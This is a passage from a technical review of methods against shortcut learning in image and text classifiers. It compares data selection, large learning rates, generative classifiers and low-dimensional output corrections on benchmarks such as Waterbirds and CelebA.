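In the running example, the biased network would ideally assign a probability of 0.95 to the answer the landscape indicates. The second network then starts with a gradient weight of 0.05 on each majority picture and 0.95 on each minority picture. These weights cancel for the landscape, so the gradient doesn't push the second network to learn it. They add up for the animal, but only to 0.19 of the normal gradient. The second network therefore learns the core feature no faster, but learns it separately from the landscape.

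On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi compared the second network's losses with those of a network trained on the birds alone. The two sets of losses had a cosine similarity of 0.918 on the 100 examples with the hardest core features, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Training on the final selection raised worst-group accuracy to 91.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth of the data and 81.2% for all of it. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

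The method uses no group labels, even for tuning, and other networks can reuse the selected data. But it requires training two networks on the full dataset first. Its biased network also has to learn the shortcut before the core feature, and the four datasets don't include a case where the shortcut is nearly as complex as the core feature.

### Larger learning rates

A large learning rate may weaken a shortcut by making the network overconfident in it. This is the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Large steps make the weights and output scores grow quickly, so a network that follows the shortcut soon makes very confident mistakes on minority examples. The running example shows the effect of doubling the scores of the best shortcut-only classifier:

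| Landscape score | Majority loss | Minority loss | Majority gradient weight | Minority gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 49 | 150 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 5.89 | 2.6 | 295 | 2.6 | 49.9 |

The two groups' pushes on the landscape weight cancel when the score is 2.94. At 5.89, the minority supplies 95% of the gradient, which pushes strongly against the landscape. The total push toward the animal has fallen from 95 to about 52, but each step is larger. With small steps, the score would settle near 2.94 instead of overshooting to 5.89.

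Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate up to the point where training began to break down. In general, accuracy rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each range, measured on the worst group for CelebA and on balanced test data elsewhere:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity strings | Simpler parity | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
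| Colored MNIST | Color | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits side by side | Brighter digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Dominoes with ten classes | Digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | Type of alteration | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| CelebA | Gender | Pretrained transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The effect depends heavily on the network. On Colored MNIST, a simple fully connected network gained only about 3 points. The gain on CelebA was also modest, and the model still misclassified more than half of the examples in the worst-performing group.

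The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. Networks did better on balanced data if minority examples had at some point supplied a larger share of a batch's loss. Barsbey and colleagues also tested a rival explanation by Puli and colleagues, that large learning rates keep margins more equal. They divided the average majority loss by the average minority loss, a ratio that would be 1 if the margins were equal. On the two-digit images, the ratio was 0.0095 with a small learning rate and 0.0000074 with a large one, so the losses were less equal in the large-rate networks, which were the more robust ones.

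Tuning other settings gave nearly the same accuracy. On the ten-class dominoes, the best learning rate gave 47.5%, the best weight decay 47.1%, the best momentum 46.4% and the best batch size 46.2%. Higher momentum also makes the effective steps larger, so these results don't necessarily have separate causes. Using a large learning rate doesn't require knowledge of the shortcut, but the proposed mechanism requires minority examples. At p = 1 there are none, so a network that follows the shortcut makes no confident mistakes in training.

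Networks trained with large learning rates also lost less accuracy when pruned. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the filters from an 18-layer network trained on Colored MNIST. On average, the network kept 77% of its accuracy at the best learning rate and 25% at the worst. The more robust network may therefore use fewer directions in its computation, but the test doesn't distinguish directions that respond to color from those that respond to the digit.

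### Modeling the whole input

An ordinary classifier can stop learning about a picture once it is confident of the label. A *generative classifier* instead learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given its label, and chooses the label with the largest p(x | y)p(y). To model a picture of a cow on grass, it has to model the cow as well as the grass, so the training signal for the cow should continue after the network has learned the grass.

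For images, Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture, the model removes noise from it under each possible label, and the label with the smallest error wins. For text, they trained a language model with a marker for the label at the start of each passage. They trained every network from scratch and used only familiar data for tuning. The table gives accuracy on familiar data, followed by accuracy on the worst group or on shifted data:

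| Dataset | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best other correction | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

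Generative classifiers did best on shifted data in all five cases, but the reasons may differ. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, their accuracy on shifted data was about what their accuracy on familiar data would predict, so they may just have learned more from the available pictures. CelebA and CivilComments are better evidence of a specific effect on shortcuts, because the generative classifiers did better on the worst group than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar data. But on CelebA they beat equal sampling of the classes by only half a point, and on CivilComments they lost 11 points on familiar data.

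Li and colleagues tested the starvation explanation by measuring gradients on CivilComments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority examples soon almost vanished. In the generative classifier, it rose slightly over training and stayed similar for majority and minority examples. This is what the explanation predicts, but much of the remaining gradient may come from words that have nothing to do with toxicity.

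Another of their tests, which trained the same architecture on three different tasks, complicates the explanation. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted the label, 35.4% when it predicted both the text and the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the text given the label. The second task also keeps a training signal for every feature of the text, but it didn't improve worst-group accuracy, so learning more features is evidently not enough. How the classifier combines them seems to matter at least as much, which fits the success of refitting the last layer.

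Linear discriminant analysis, a linear generative classifier, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. If features vary independently within each class, the method weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. Suppose the core feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation σ, and the shortcut is ±B and matches the label with probability p = 0.9. With unlimited data, the core feature then contributes 2/σ² to a typical score, and the shortcut contributes 1.6B²/(0.36B²) ≈ 4.4, which does not depend on its strength B.

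The shortcut contributes only 5% as much as the core feature if σ = 0.15, but 80% as much if σ = 0.6. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on σ in experiments with more than 1,000 noise features. At σ = 0.15, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, the ordinary linear classifier, needed thousands to stop relying on it. At σ = 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, so it helps only if the core feature is one of them.

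Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features than the generative classifier did. A generative network has to represent the grass, the sky and the twig because they are all part of the picture. It could therefore represent more nuisance features than an ordinary network and still rely on them less.

The main drawback is the computation needed to classify each input. A language model has to read the text once for each class, and a diffusion model has to process many noisy copies of an image for each class. Li and colleagues consider this impractical at present, especially for diffusion models, though each model took only two to three days to train on a single GPU.

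### Limiting the directions that can change

Gourabathina and colleagues keep an ordinary network and correct its output in only a few directions. They train the network on 80% of the data, freeze it, and compute its representation h(x) for the other 20%. They give more weight to examples whose correct label the network considers unlikely, and find the directions in which these weighted representations vary most. If the columns of V are the k strongest directions, the corrected score is

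s′(x) = s(x) + a · Vᵀh(x),

where only the k numbers in a can change.

Adjusting the output weights along one direction can be enough to remove reliance on the shortcut. In the last-layer retraining example, the network has h(x) = (0.5·x_core, 2·x_short) and gives a cow on sand a score of −1.5. If nearly all the weight falls on minority pictures, the strongest direction is (0.24, −0.97), which lies mostly along the landscape feature. Moving the output weights 1.03 units in this direction changes them from (1, 1) to about (1.25, 0). Every cow then scores about 0.6, whatever the landscape.

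The method needs no group labels. The table compares it with a version that can change the whole output layer, where figures are available for both:

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: few directions | Worst group: whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | |
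| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.3% | 56.4% |

The restriction helped on all five datasets. A full update can more easily fit the few heavily weighted examples by accidental details, so this is some evidence that limiting memorization matters. But on the X-rays, the simpler method of refitting the classifier with equal numbers from each class gave 74.6%, almost the same as the restricted correction. Average accuracy on the X-rays fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

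In an artificial task, Gourabathina and colleagues gave each of K minority groups its own relevant direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered only when the correction could use K directions. Choosing directions by ordinary variance, without weighting the errors, didn't help no matter how many directions were used.

On five of seven real datasets, fewer than 0.5% of the available directions contained over 95% of the weighted variation. For a representation with 2,048 entries, that is about ten directions. Strong weighting can produce this result by itself, so the result does not establish that shortcut errors involve few directions. If ten examples hold nearly all the weight, their representations can vary in at most nine directions. These directions can also include the core feature.

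The correction adds little training time. It can't supply a core feature that the representation lacks, and mislabeled examples can distort it because they look like errors. Like last-layer retraining, it removes no nuisance directions from the representation. The restriction limits which of those directions the corrected output can start or stop using.

### Comparing the remedies

CelebA is the only dataset on which all four groups of researchers tested these changes to the loss, the learning rate, the model and the output layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the lowest result in the tested range as the baseline for the learning rate:

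| Change | Baseline | After the change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on output scores | 40.4% | 83.2% | ResNet-50, four tuned settings |
| Correction in few directions | 57.6% | 82.8% | ResNet-50, pretrained |
| Generative classifier | 50.5% | 69.4% | Diffusion model, from scratch |
| Larger learning rate | 40.9% | 48.2% | Transformer, pretrained |

These figures can't be used to rank the remedies, because the baselines differ by 17 points. On Waterbirds, baselines range from 32.2% for networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch to 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi's class-balanced networks. This 49-point difference is larger than the gain from any remedy tested on that dataset. The starting weights and tuning rules can therefore matter as much as the remedy.

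Comparisons within a study give better evidence about causes than comparisons across studies. Balancing the groups usually helps, so the correlation between the shortcut and the label contributes to shortcut reliance. The restricted correction works better than a full update of the output layer, which suggests that memorization also contributes. The evidence on gradient starvation is more mixed, because the score penalty helped on some datasets but training the model to predict both the text and the label did not help.

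None of these comparisons includes a count of nuisance directions, so they don't show whether any remedy made the nuisance feature space smaller. The pathology fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues did make the hospital much less detectable in the representation. But it directly targeted scanner and stain differences, so it shows that training can reduce a nuisance response, not that a shortcut had enlarged it.
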